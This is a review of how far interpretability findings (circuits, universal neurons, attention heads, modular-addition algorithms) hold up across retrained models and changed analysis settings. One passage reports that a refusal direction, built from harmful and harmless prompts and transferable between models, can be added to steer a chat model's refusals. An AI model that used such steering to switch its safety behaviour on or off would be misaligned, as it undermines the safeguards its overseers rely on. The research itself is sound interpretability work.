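# How well interpretability findings survive changes in seed, architecture, tokeniser and analysis settings

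## What interpretability findings claim and what can change beneath them

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the internal parts of a neural network produce its behaviour. Researchers try to work out, usually in a trained language model, which components pick out a repeated name, for example, or which pattern of internal numbers goes with a refusal to answer. Most findings come from one trained model and one set of analysis tools. But training involves chance, because the software sets the network's initial weights at random and feeds in the training text in a random order. A number called the seed determines both. Using the same recipe with another seed gives a retrained model, which has different weights but usually much the same abilities.

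Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *The MultiBERTs* that an experiment on a single trained model supports conclusions only about that model, while researchers often want conclusions about the procedure that produced it (the architecture, training data, initialisation and loss function). They released 25 copies of the language model BERT-Base, trained with different initial weights and data order, so that others could check a result on more than one. Interpretability findings have the same problem, and they can also depend on the settings of the tools used to obtain them.

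### One token through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Raschka finds in *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison* that recent models are structurally close to GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025) sets out the whole path from text to prediction in a few equations.

A tokeniser cuts a text such as "The Colosseum is in" into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model looks up a vector, a list of *d* numbers, for each token. GPT-2 adds a second vector that encodes the token's position, while most newer models encode position inside the attention heads. The result is the starting value of the residual stream at that position. Each later layer computes a vector from the stream and adds it back, so the stream is a running total. This description of the transformer comes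 from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, by Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021).

Attention heads move information between positions. At the last token, "in", a head multiplies the stream by a learned matrix to get a query vector *q*. At every position *j*, it uses two more matrices to get a key *k*ⱼ and a value *v*ⱼ. The score of position *j* is *q*·*k*ⱼ / √*d*_key, where *d*_key is the number of entries in the key. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. The head takes the weighted sum of the values, multiplies it by an output matrix and adds the result to the stream at "in". A mask stops each position from reading later ones, so information moves only forwards.

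The feed-forward layer handles each position separately:

FF(x) = W₂ φ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

Each row of W₁, with its bias, defines one neuron, and the neuron's activation is the output of the activation function φ. The matching column of W₂ determines what the neuron adds to the stream. ReLU, the simplest choice of φ, replaces negative numbers with zero, and GELU is a smooth variant of it. Many current models have replaced GELU with SwiGLU, which multiplies two separate projections of the input together.

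After the last layer, one more matrix converts the vector at "in" into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. A model with the right fact assigns "Rome" a high probability.

### Normalisation

Transformers also rescale vectors on the way, because the running total can otherwise grow out of control. Layer normalisation takes a vector x with *d* entries and computes

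LayerNorm(x) = γ ⊙ (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + β

Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the *d* entries, ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, γ and β are learned vectors, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. RMSNorm drops the mean and the shift β:

RMSNorm(x) = γ ⊙ x / RMS(x), with RMS(x) = √((x₁² + … + x_d²) / d)

Llama, Mistral and Qwen models use RMSNorm, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). Designers also choose where the operation goes. Writing Block for either an attention layer or a feed-forward layer, the options are:

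- post-norm: y = Norm(x + Block(x))
- pre-norm: y = x + Block(Norm(x))
- sandwich norm: y = x + Norm(Block(Norm(x)))

The original 2017 transformer used post-norm, Llama 3 uses pre-norm and Gemma 2 uses sandwich norm. In *Peri-LN*, named after their term for sandwich norm, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained models of 400 million to 3.2 billion parameters under each scheme. The variance of the residual stream stayed roughly constant with depth under post-norm, grew exponentially under pre-norm once training was under way, and grew about linearly under sandwich norm. An unusually large activation at a late layer therefore partly reflects the choice of normalisation scheme.

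### Kinds of finding and the tests behind them

The smallest unit that researchers make claims about is usually the neuron. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) reports one that activates almost exactly when the previous token contains a comma. Claims about attention heads concern where information comes from. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) describes an induction head as helping to detect that the current token occurred earlier in the text and to predict the token that followed it then.

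A larger claim is that a model contains a circuit, a set of components and connections that together carry out a behaviour. The standard example is the circuit in GPT-2 that completes "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to" with "Mary".

Other findings concern directions in the residual stream, which need not correspond to any single component. In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) build a refusal direction by averaging the stream vectors of 128 harmful instructions and subtracting the average for 128 harmless ones. Adding that direction to the stream makes a chat model refuse harmless requests. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) supplies directions without labelled examples. It is a second network trained to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. Each direction on the list is an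 SAE feature. One feature might be active on legal text and close to zero elsewhere.

Evidence for such claims comes mostly from interventions. Ablation replaces a component's output with zeros (zero ablation) or with its average over a dataset (mean ablation), and records how the behaviour changes. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider mean ablation slightly more principled, since zero has no special meaning for an activation. Activation patching is more selective. To find where a model handles the landmark in "The Colosseum is in", a researcher runs it on "The Louvre is in" and saves the activations, then runs the Colosseum prompt while overwriting one component's activation with its saved value. If the prediction moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", that component carries information about the landmark. Both prompts are English sentences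 about location, so patching does not identify components that handle only those properties.

Two careful researchers can find different circuits in the same model if they copy in different directions. Copying from the altered prompt into the original tests whether a component is necessary, while copying from the original into the altered prompt tests whether it is sufficient. If two heads do the same job and either is enough, breaking one changes nothing, so a test of necessity on single heads misses both, but restoring either one brings the behaviour back. If both heads are needed, breaking either one disrupts the behaviour, but restoring only one doesn't bring it back, so a test of sufficiency on single heads misses both.

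A probe is a simple classifier that reads a property from a model's activations without intervening on them. Armstrong and colleagues build a sentiment probe by taking the difference between the mean vectors of 50 positive and 50 negative film reviews and setting the threshold halfway between the means. On 500 further reviews, it scored between 67% and 96% across eleven models, where chance is 50%. A good score shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it.

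### Four levels of agreement

When someone reports that two models "learned the same thing", the phrase could mean several things. Gurnee and colleagues distinguish four.

| Level | What the two models share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | Input-output behaviour | Both give the same next-token predictions |
| Algorithmic | The steps of the computation | Both sort a string by the same procedure |
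| Representational | The information in their activations | Both encode a token's absolute position |
| Implementation | Specialised individual components | Both contain a neuron for French text |

Agreement at any level comes in degrees, from formal identity down to a loose resemblance.

The refusal direction shows that a finding can hold across models at one level but not at another. Llama-3.2-1B has 16 layers and Llama-3.1-70B has 80. Armstrong and colleagues ran both on the same unlabelled prompts and fitted a linear map from the small model's residual stream to the large one's. They used this map to convert the small model's refusal direction, then added the result to the large model's stream. It produced 101% of the extra refusals that the large model's own direction produces. The representational claim therefore holds, because what one stream encodes about harmful requests corresponds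 linearly to what the other encodes. A claim that individual parts correspond fails, because 16 layers cannot be paired one to one with 80. The experiment doesn't show whether the models use the same algorithm, since they could arrive at matching directions by different steps.

### Why the parts do not line up

Even two models of identical shape give no ready-made pairing of parts. Let P be a permutation matrix, which only reorders the entries of a vector. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, replace W₁ with PW₁, b₁ with Pb₁ and W₂ with W₂Pᵀ. The new feed-forward layer computes

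W₂Pᵀ φ(PW₁x + Pb₁) + b₂ = W₂PᵀP φ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ = FF(x)

The first step works because φ treats each entry separately, so reordering before or after it gives the same result. The second works because PᵀP is the identity matrix. The medium-sized GPT-2 has 4,096 neurons per feed-forward layer, so each layer has 4,096! equivalent orderings, a number about 13,000 digits long. Attention heads within a layer can also be reordered freely, because the model adds their outputs. The label "neuron 512 of layer 3" therefore identifies a neuron only within one model, and the neuron in that position in a retrained model may be unrelated.

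The residual stream can be rotated as well as reordered. A rotation R leaves the length of a vector unchanged, so RMS(Rx) = RMS(x) and, without the learned scale γ, RMSNorm(Rx) = R·RMSNorm(x). In a pre-norm model one can fold γ into the next matrix, then multiply every matrix that writes to the stream by R on the left and every matrix that reads from it by Rᵀ on the right. The rotations cancel, and the model computes the same function in different coordinates. The same R must be used for the embeddings, all the layers and the output matrix, as *ARO* (2026) makes explicit. Plain LayerNorm breaks the symmetry, because subtracting the mean singles out the direction in which all entries are equal. But that subtraction is linear, and Theus and colleagues absorb it into the neighbouring matrices, which leaves an equivalent model with RMSNorm.

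In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) trained a transformer using an RMSNorm with a single learned scale, then rotated all the model's matrices at random. The test loss, about 3.02, changed by far less than it does between seeds.

In trained models, however, not all axes are alike. In a 200-million-parameter model with an ordinary LayerNorm, the same researchers found that at a typical layer 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates reached absolute values above 6. If the axes were arbitrary, large features should spread thinly over many coordinates. The researchers suspect the cause is the training algorithm Adam, which rescales each weight's update separately, but they did not establish this. A single coordinate can therefore be worth studying, but there is no reason to expect its counterpart in a retrained model to have the same number.

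Comparing models therefore requires searching for an alignment first. Theus and colleagues look for the neuron permutations, the pairing of heads and the single rotation of the residual stream that bring two models closest together. They then measure the loss along the straight line λθ_A + (1 − λ)θ_B between the two sets of weights, for λ from 0 to 1. Between independently trained GPT-2 models, and between image models of the same family, they found lines along which the loss rises little or not at all. Earlier methods that only reordered neurons often left a clear rise in loss. A report that two networks differ is therefore reliable only if the search for an alignment was good enough to find a match if one existed.

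### Changes in the model and changes in the analysis

Gurnee and colleagues list what can vary in a model: the seed, the size, the architecture, the content and order of the training data, the loss function, the optimiser and any later fine-tuning. They regard a new seed as the smallest of these changes, which makes it a natural first test. If a finding does not survive a new seed, there is little reason to expect it to survive a new tokeniser.

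The analysis can also vary while the model stays the same. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a circuit as an estimate. A researcher samples prompts, uses them to estimate an importance score for each component, and then selects components with a rule that has its own thresholds. New prompts change the scores, and a small change in scores can push many components across a threshold. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, report that rephrasing the prompts alone changes the circuit.

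Papers use "seed" to refer to different things. Gurnee and colleagues' five seeds are five separately trained GPT-2 models. Armstrong and colleagues also report five seeds, but they redraw the prompts and control directions for each one and keep every model's weights fixed. An SAE also has its own training seed, so two SAEs with different seeds can be trained on the same unchanged model. Good agreement across seeds may therefore not be evidence that a finding survives retraining the model.

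Changing only the analysis can greatly change a result, as the transfer of refusal directions between models shows. Averaged over 100 pairs of models, directions transferred using a map fitted only on school mathematics problems recovered 2% of the native effect. A map fitted on ordinary questions recovered 54%. When the researchers added 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts to the fitting data, the transferred directions recovered 102%. Someone who had tried only the mathematics map would have concluded that these models share no usable refusal direction.

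Separating the effect of retraining from variation in the analysis requires a baseline, obtained by repeating the analysis on one model. Suppose circuits from two retrained models have a Jaccard overlap of 0.5, meaning that half the connections in either circuit appear in both. If two runs of the analysis on one model, with fresh prompts, also overlap by 0.5, the comparison between seeds has found no effect of retraining. If the repeat runs overlap by 0.95, the lower overlap between seeds shows an effect of retraining.

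An insensitive method can also make the opposite error, in which different mechanisms look alike. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, guarded against this with a positive control. They trained small transformers on a task with two rules, one requiring copying from the prompt and the other requiring recall of a memorised pairing. In six of these models, direct ablation confirmed that the rules relied on different groups of components. They then ran their circuit comparison, which detected the difference.

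## Modular addition: one learned algorithm or several?

Modular addition gives the remainder when a + b is divided by n, so 8 + 6 = 2 modulo 12, as on a clock face. The task is good for testing whether different networks learn the same algorithm, because researchers can fully analyse a network trained on it. With n = 59 there are only 3,481 possible inputs, so a researcher can run every one, and a single transformer layer is enough to solve the task. The mathematics is also well established. Any function of the numbers modulo n is a sum of waves that repeat every n steps, so a Fourier transform of a neuron's activations shows exactly which waves they contain.

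Even under these conditions, researchers have disagreed since 2023 about what the networks do.

### The clock

In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered a one-layer transformer trained on addition modulo 113 and found that it represents numbers as angles. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) named this three-step algorithm the clock.

The embedding places each number a at the point (cos ka, sin ka) on a circle, where k = 2πf/n is the angular frequency and f is a whole number between 1 and n − 1. Adding n to a moves the point around the circle f times, back to where it started, so numbers that are equal modulo n share the same point.

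Second, the network adds the two angles, using the school identities

cos(k(a + b)) = cos ka · cos kb − sin ka · sin kb

sin(k(a + b)) = sin ka · cos kb + cos ka · sin kb

Third, it compares the result with every candidate answer c by taking the dot product with (cos kc, sin kc), which gives

score(c) = cos(k(a + b − c))

When n is prime, this reaches its maximum of 1 only at the correct answer.

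The second step requires multiplying a function of a by a function of b. Attention can do this because a head multiplies its values by weights that depend on the input.

### The pizza

Zhong and colleagues removed that multiplication by fixing the attention weights so that every head gave both tokens equal weight. The attention layer could then only add the two embeddings. The networks still learned the task, but by a different method.

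Write u for k(a + b)/2, the average of the two angles, and v for k(a − b)/2, half the gap between them. The midpoint of the two embeddings is then

½(cos ka + cos kb, sin ka + sin kb) = (cos v · cos u, cos v · sin u)

The midpoint lies inside the circle, on a line through the centre at angle u. All pairs with the same sum modulo n have midpoints on the same line, though some fall on opposite sides of the centre. The lines divide the disc into slices, hence the name, and the network has to compute which slice the midpoint is in.

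To do so it must double the angle and ignore the side. Absolute values do both, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t for every t. If the midpoint is (x, y), then

|x| − |y| ≈ |cos(k(a − b)/2)| · cos(k(a + b))

The same trick with axes turned by 45 degrees gives the matching sine. ReLU neurons compute absolute values easily, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The comparison with each candidate c then works as in the clock, and the result is

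score(c) = |cos(k(a − b)/2)| · cos(k(a + b − c))

The extra factor depends on how far apart the two inputs are. For example, with n = 59 and a single frequency, k = 2π/59, the factor is about 0.86 when a − b = 10, which reduces the output only slightly. When a − b = 29, the two points are almost opposite each other, so their midpoint is close to the centre and the factor is about 0.03. The correct answer then scores only about 0.00015 higher than the next-best answer, compared with 0.006 for a clock with the same frequency. A second frequency can correct this. At k = 4π/59, the factor for a − b = 29 is 0.999. A pizza network therefore needs several frequencies, chosen so that every pair has a large enough factor in at least one of them.

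Trained networks show this dependence. When Zhong and colleagues reduced the embeddings of one pizza network to a single circle, accuracy fell to 32.8%, and the network failed completely at particular values of a − b. With three circles, accuracy was 91.4%. A clock network's accuracy did not depend on a − b even with one circle, and it reached 100% with three.

### Moving networks from one to the other

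To find out what determines which algorithm a model learns, Zhong and colleagues introduced an attention rate α. They replaced each head's attention matrix M with αM + (1 − α)J, where J is a matrix of ones, so that attention is constant at α = 0 and ordinary at α = 1. They trained many one-layer transformers from scratch, drawing α at random between 0 and 1 and the width between 32 and 512.

They told the algorithms apart with two measures. Gradient symmetricity measures how similarly an output score responds to a small change in the embedding of a and to the same change in the embedding of b. The pizza algorithm depends only on the sum of the embeddings, so the two responses match and the measure is near 1, whereas the clock algorithm multiplies the inputs, so the responses generally differ. Distance irrelevance measures how much the correct answer's score varies among pairs with the same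 a − b, relative to its variation across all pairs. A low value means that a − b accounts for most of the variation, as the pizza formula predicts.

| | Constant attention (pizza) | Ordinary attention (clock) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 0.99 | 0.33 |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |

At a width of 128, networks switched fairly sharply from pizza to clock as α rose. Wider networks switched at higher α, and the boundary on a plot of width against attention rate was nearly straight. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the linear layers gain more from extra width than attention does, so a wide network needs stronger attention before it learns the clock. The pattern held when they replaced ReLU with GELU. But the boundary is only a tendency, since after several attempts at width 1,024 with ordinary attention, they obtained a network that scored as a clear pizza.

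Their map also leaves out most of the networks, because it covers only those whose embeddings form near-perfect circles. These were 34% of the one-layer transformers that solved the task and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. Among the rest, they found embeddings shaped like lines or looping three-dimensional curves, but did not work out how those networks add. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) nonetheless lists Zhong and colleagues' study among seven that support circular structure as "a robust empirical regularity".

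Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, then looked inside the pizza's feed-forward layer. They trained 151 constant-attention transformers, with each seed fixing both the initial weights and the split between training and validation pairs. In a typical network, neuron i responds to a wave with some phase φᵢ and writes to the output a wave with phase 2φᵢ. The phases spread roughly evenly round the circle, so the sum over neurons approximates an integral:

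∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c)), for φ from −π to π

Each neuron supplies one rectangle under the curve. This description fits many of the 151 networks, but not all. In 100 of them, every neuron's main input frequency matched its main output frequency, and in 78 of those 100, the phase doubling also held closely at every important frequency.

When Yip and colleagues fitted formulas to the whole output of their main network, the clock formula fitted better than the pizza formula, with an R² of 0.98 against 0.86, although attention in this network cannot multiply anything. This is because most neurons also carry a weaker wave at twice their main frequency, which compensates for the pizza algorithm's weakness. Its contribution is strongest and positive for the pairs where the pizza factor is close to zero. A network's outputs can therefore follow the clock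 formula even when its parts implement the pizza algorithm. Zhong and colleagues had seen similar doubled-frequency circles in their pizza network but found them nearly useless by the end of training, and suspected that weight decay, a penalty on large weights, had pruned them. Yip and colleagues used a far smaller weight decay (0.01 against 2), which may explain why the weaker wave remained useful in their network.

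### One algorithm at a higher level

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that the clock and the pizza are two implementations of one algorithm, which it calls the approximate Chinese remainder theorem.

The Chinese remainder theorem recovers a number from its remainders. If a number modulo 91 leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10, because no other number below 91 leaves both remainders. This does not work modulo 59, because 59 is prime, but a wave can still sort the numbers into approximate groups. With n = 59 and frequency f = 2, the wave cos(2πfx/n) is close to its maximum at x = 58, 29, 0, 30 and 1, because doubling these numbers gives −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 modulo 59. McCracken and colleagues call such a set an approximate coset. A neuron's activity is evidence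 that the answer lies in one of these sets, and the output layer selects the number that the sets from several frequencies have in common.

They also calculated how many frequencies this takes. If a network sums m clock scores with randomly chosen frequencies, then with probability at least ρ the correct answer beats every other by more than δm, provided that

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

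For n = 59, ρ = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the right-hand side is about 3.3, so four frequencies are enough. Most of Yip and colleagues' networks had three to five. The number needed grows only logarithmically with n, as did the counts that McCracken and colleagues measured in trained networks.

For their main test, they trained feed-forward networks and transformers with one to four layers, including both of Zhong and colleagues' attention types. They then replaced the neurons' activations with fitted waves, and accuracy stayed at 100% over much of the range of training settings. A sum of one wave in a and one wave in b was enough in the first layer, but later layers of transformers also needed waves in a + b.

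The exception is a network with a single hidden layer and no trainable embedding, which learns all 29 available frequencies for n = 59. Adding either a trainable embedding or a second hidden layer reduces the number to a handful, and McCracken and colleagues do not know why.

The unified account is true partly because its conditions are easy to meet. McCracken and colleagues' central theorem is that neurons are active on approximate cosets, and they note in the proof that any sinusoidal neuron satisfies this. Their more substantive results are the empirical findings that neurons are sinusoidal and use few frequencies. Neither finding contradicts Zhong and colleagues, and McCracken and colleagues themselves describe the clock and the pizza as very different circuits that fit one template.

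### Whether the clock occurs at all

Several of the same researchers went further in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, December 2025). They concluded that models with uniform attention and models with trainable attention learn the same algorithm, with equivalent geometry, and that the clock representation does not arise naturally in practice.

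Their argument against the clock assumes that each first-layer neuron computes cos(ka + φ) + cos(kb + ψ) before the activation function. If φ = ψ in every neuron, the neurons at that frequency depend on only two numbers, cos ka + cos kb and sin ka + sin kb. Plotted over all inputs, these fill a disc, the same disc of midpoints that the pizza uses. If φ and ψ vary independently, the neurons depend on four numbers, and the inputs form a torus, the surface of a ring. Neither case can produce the clock's circle, but the strength of this argument depends on how well real neurons fit the assumed form.

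The pizza and clock networks that Zhong and colleagues had released fit the prediction well. In both, two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variance in a group of neurons at one frequency, and the plots showed a disc. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also trained 703 networks of each of four types and recorded which input pair activated each neuron most. Under both uniform and trainable attention, these pairs clustered where a = b, as matching phases predict. The distributions of these pairs under the two kinds of attention were 0.03 apart on a standard distance measure, where zero means identical. The distribution for trainable attention was 0.17 from that for networks that receive the two embeddings side by side instead of added, which learned the torus.

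The torus can also produce clock-like outputs. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that if ReLU neurons have independent random phases φ and ψ, and each writes to the output with phase φ + ψ, the probability of a right answer approaches 1 as the number of neurons grows. Averaging over the phases removes any dependence on a − b, so the scores follow the clock formula without attention.

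Still, "the same algorithm" overstates what Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues measured. Every difference between the two attention types was statistically significant. The distance on gradient symmetricity was 0.78, which they label very strong. They found that some neurons in the trainable-attention networks carry a wave in a + b, the product that defines the clock. The researchers describe attention in these networks as a weak non-linearity.

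A disc that captures 99% of the variance can also miss what matters for the hardest pairs. At the lowest frequency, when a − b = 29, the squared length of the midpoint is about 0.14% of its average over all pairs. The variance the disc leaves out, up to 1%, could be larger than the disc's signal for those pairs. This might explain why Zhong and colleagues' clock network looks like a disc but shows no weakness at particular values of a − b when only one circle is left.

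### From addition to other groups

Modular addition is one example of a group, a set of elements with a rule for combining any two and a way to undo each one. Another is S₅, the 120 ways of rearranging five objects, combined by doing one after another. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that networks trained to combine elements of any group use a generalised clock. A representation ρ assigns a matrix to each element so that ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). On their account, the network looks up ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiplies them to get ρ(ab), and scores each candidate c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹), which is largest when c = ab. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2cos(k(a + b − c)), twice the clock's score.

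They tested seven groups in two architectures with four seeds each, and reported that every network fitted this account. But across 50 networks retrained on S₅, which representations the networks used and how many varied with the seed, even with identical training data. They called this weak universality, meaning that networks share a family of possible circuits, but which of them a given network learns is partly arbitrary.

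Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the experiment for S₅ and the larger S₆ and reached a different conclusion. They found no evidence of matrix multiplication, except in the trivial case where the matrices are +1 or −1. Instead, a typical neuron tests whether the combined rearrangement puts a particular object in a particular position. It assigns each of the two inputs one of five values (4, 2, 0, −2 or −4), and the two values cancel exactly when the condition holds. Twenty-five such tests identify any element of S₅. The rearrangements that pass one test form a coset, the exact version of McCracken and colleagues' blurred groups.

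Much of the earlier evidence fits both theories. A network that counts the cosets shared by ab and c never multiplies matrices, but its scores still correlate with the traces that Chughtai and colleagues had measured. Stander and colleagues therefore looked for interventions whose effects the two theories predict differently. In their account, a neuron only needs to distinguish zero from non-zero sums, and ReLU interferes by turning negative sums into zero, so replacing ReLU with the absolute value should improve a trained network. Across 128 networks, this replacement cut the average loss from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³, which the matrix account does not predict. Flipping the sign of one input's contribution reduced accuracy to 0%, while flipping the signs of both left it at 100%.

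Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) revised the description again in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, proposing the ρ-set circuit. They tested it with compact proofs, which use an explanation of a network to guarantee its performance with less computation than running every input. The task is still in use. For example, *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) trains networks on 40% of the S₅ multiplication table and tests them on the other 8,640 pairs.

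### Networks or levels of description

Two teams used the same architecture and the same S₅ task but disagreed about how the networks solved it. One said that the neurons multiply matrices and the other that they test coset membership. An intervention favoured the coset explanation. Retraining more networks would not have settled the dispute, because the original analysis gave the same answer on every seed.

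The dispute over modular addition is mostly about the level of description. McCracken and colleagues use "algorithm" for a strategy of the whole network, while Zhong and colleagues use it for the steps by which one frequency produces its score. These are different levels of agreement between models, as set out earlier, so both groups can be right. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, however, raise the factual question of whether trainable attention multiplies the inputs to any important degree. Their evidence makes a pure clock in the first layer unlikely, but it does not show that the two kinds of network are identical.

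The useful level of description depends on what someone needs to predict. The unified account predicts that a retrained network with an embedding layer will again use sinusoidal neurons and a handful of frequencies. It does not predict which frequencies, or which sums will fail first if the network loses some of them. Predicting which sums will fail requires knowing whether the factor |cos(k(a − b)/2)| is present.

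## Neurons and attention heads in models retrained from new seeds

Nobody has worked out the full algorithm of a language model, so researchers compare retrained models part by part. They look for a neuron or attention head in one model that has a counterpart in another.

Even the outputs of retrained models agree only roughly. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) measured how far the predictions of models trained from different seeds differ, using the KL divergence, which is zero when two models give every possible next token the same probability. After an initial uniform phase, the models converge sharply and then diverge sharply. The larger models then slowly reconverge, faster as size increases, but the smaller ones never do. The models also agree more on frequent tokens and function words than on rare tokens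 and content words. Most of the studies below used small models, which may agree less than large ones would.

### Neurons with counterparts

Gurnee and colleagues searched five separately trained GPT-2 medium models for neurons that are active on the same text. They ran 100 million tokens through every model and recorded each neuron's activations. For each neuron in the first model, they calculated its correlation with every neuron in each of the other four and kept the highest value. The arbitrary ordering of neurons doesn't matter, because the search covers all of them.

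The highest of 98,304 correlations can be large by luck, so the researchers also needed a baseline. They multiplied the activations of each layer by a random matrix, which turns the layer's neurons into random mixtures of one another, and repeated the search on the mixtures. The excess correlation of neuron *i* is

ϱᵢ = average over the other models of [maxⱼ ρ(i, j) − maxⱼ ρ̄(i, j)]

where ρ̄ is the correlation with a mixture. The mixtures carry roughly the same information as the neurons. A high excess therefore means that one particular neuron matches, and not only that the layer encodes the property somewhere.

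Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5. In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 neurons (about 1.3%) met this threshold. The share was 1.26% in Pythia-160M and 4.16% in GPT-2 small. They suggest that larger models may have fewer universal neurons, but Pythia-160M and GPT-2 small are close in size, so size alone can't explain the difference between those two models.

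Neurons that had a counterpart in one retrained model usually had one in all of them. Among the universal neurons, the best and worst of the four matches differed by only 0.105 on average.

### What the shared neurons do

Universal neurons are usually inactive and occasionally very active, as expected of neurons that detect a single property. The inputs to other neurons roughly follow a bell curve. Universal neurons also tend to have large weights. Training penalised large weights in these models, so these neurons are probably useful.

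The most common kind of universal neuron is active on one particular word or word piece, and these neurons are mostly in the first two layers. Eighteen of the 26 letters have their own universal neuron, which is most active on the letter itself and somewhat active on tokens beginning with it. Other universal neurons respond to the previous token, the position in the text, grammatical properties such as negation, or a topic such as place names in Japan.

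In later layers, nearly all the universal neurons act directly on the prediction. Some raise the probability of a group of related tokens, and others lower it. One, for example, suppresses tokens containing an opening bracket. Gurnee and colleagues also examined the output weights of all neurons in the five models, universal or not. In every model, neurons that promote a group of tokens become more common after the halfway point, but neurons that suppress a group outnumber them at the very end. This pattern survives retraining even though about 99% of individual neurons have no close counterpart in the other models. A claim about how many neurons of a given type a layer contains can therefore be more robust than a claim about any one of those neurons.

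The search can miss features that two models share, because it only compares neurons one to one. If one model detects a topic with one neuron and another detects it with three neurons together, the correlations may all fall below the threshold.

### When shared neurons appear

Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, followed the five GPT-2 small models through training. They calculated the same excess correlation, but for one pair of models at a time, on 5 million tokens. The table gives the percentage of neurons that passed, averaged over the pairs.

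| Training steps | Threshold 0.4 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.58 | 4.74 | 2.00 |
| 200,000 | 10.99 | 5.56 | 2.35 |
| 300,000 | 11.33 | 5.71 | 2.41 |

Most universal neurons were already present a quarter of the way through training. The percentage of neurons that count as universal, 1 to 5%, depends heavily on the similarity threshold, for which Gurnee and colleagues say there is no principled value. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.4 doubles the count, and raising it to 0.6 more than halves it. The neurons counted as universal are therefore those at the upper end of a continuous range of similarity.

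Over 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at the next. The figure was above 90% in the last two layers, while layers 2 to 5 were less stable.

Nandan and colleagues also set the outputs of all the universal neurons to zero, which changed the predictions substantially. The effect was by far the largest in the first layer. This fits the finding that early universal neurons identify words, since every later layer depends on that information. They report that removing all the non-universal neurons changed little. This is hard to accept as stated, because it would mean the model works almost as well without about 94% of its feed-forward neurons. A control group of the same size as the universal group would make the comparison clearer, but the paper describes none. Universal neurons also have larger weights than average, which would give them larger effects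 whether or not other models share them.

### Matching attention heads

Attention heads are easier to compare than neurons in one respect. A head's attention weights form a table with one row and one column per token. The tokens are the same in every model given the same prompt, so researchers can compare two heads' tables directly.

Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) used this in the largest of these retraining experiments, reported in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*. They trained models in 24 configurations, which had 2, 4 or 8 layers, 8 or 16 heads per layer, feed-forward layers or none, and one of two optimisers. They also trained GPT-2 small with each optimiser, bringing the total to 26 configurations. They trained 50 models of each smaller configuration on 2 billion tokens and 5 of each GPT-2 small configuration on 9 billion, for a total of 1,210 models. A new seed here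 means a new training run from different initial weights, with the same data and settings.

They scored each head in a chosen reference model as follows:

1. Run the reference model and a retrained model on the same prompt. Flatten the two heads' attention tables into long vectors and take their cosine similarity, which is 1 if the patterns are identical and 0 if they don't overlap.
2. Average this similarity over 100 prompts.
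3. Repeat for every head in the same layer of the retrained model and keep the highest average.
4. Average these best matches over all the other retrained models.

In the 8-layer model with 8 heads per layer and feed-forward layers, the average score fell from about 1.0 in layer 1 to about 0.70 in layer 5, then rose towards the output. The least stable layer was also near the middle in the other 8-layer and 12-layer models. Allowing matches from any layer raised the scores only slightly. For most heads, the best match was at the same depth, though in the middle layers many matches came from neighbouring layers.

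Heads that do different things can score close to 0.70 on a short prompt, so that score doesn't mean that 70% of a head's behaviour is the same. On a three-token prompt, a head that always attends to the previous token and one that always attends to the first token have a cosine similarity of 0.67. They agree on two rows out of three, because the first token can only attend to itself and the second token's previous token is the first. With *n* tokens the similarity is 2/*n*, or 0.4 for five tokens and 0.04 for fifty. Bali and colleagues found that stability drops sharply as prompts grow from 5 to 50 tokens, which they attribute to more varied interactions between tokens. Part of the drop may instead occur because the first two rows make up a smaller share of a longer prompt.

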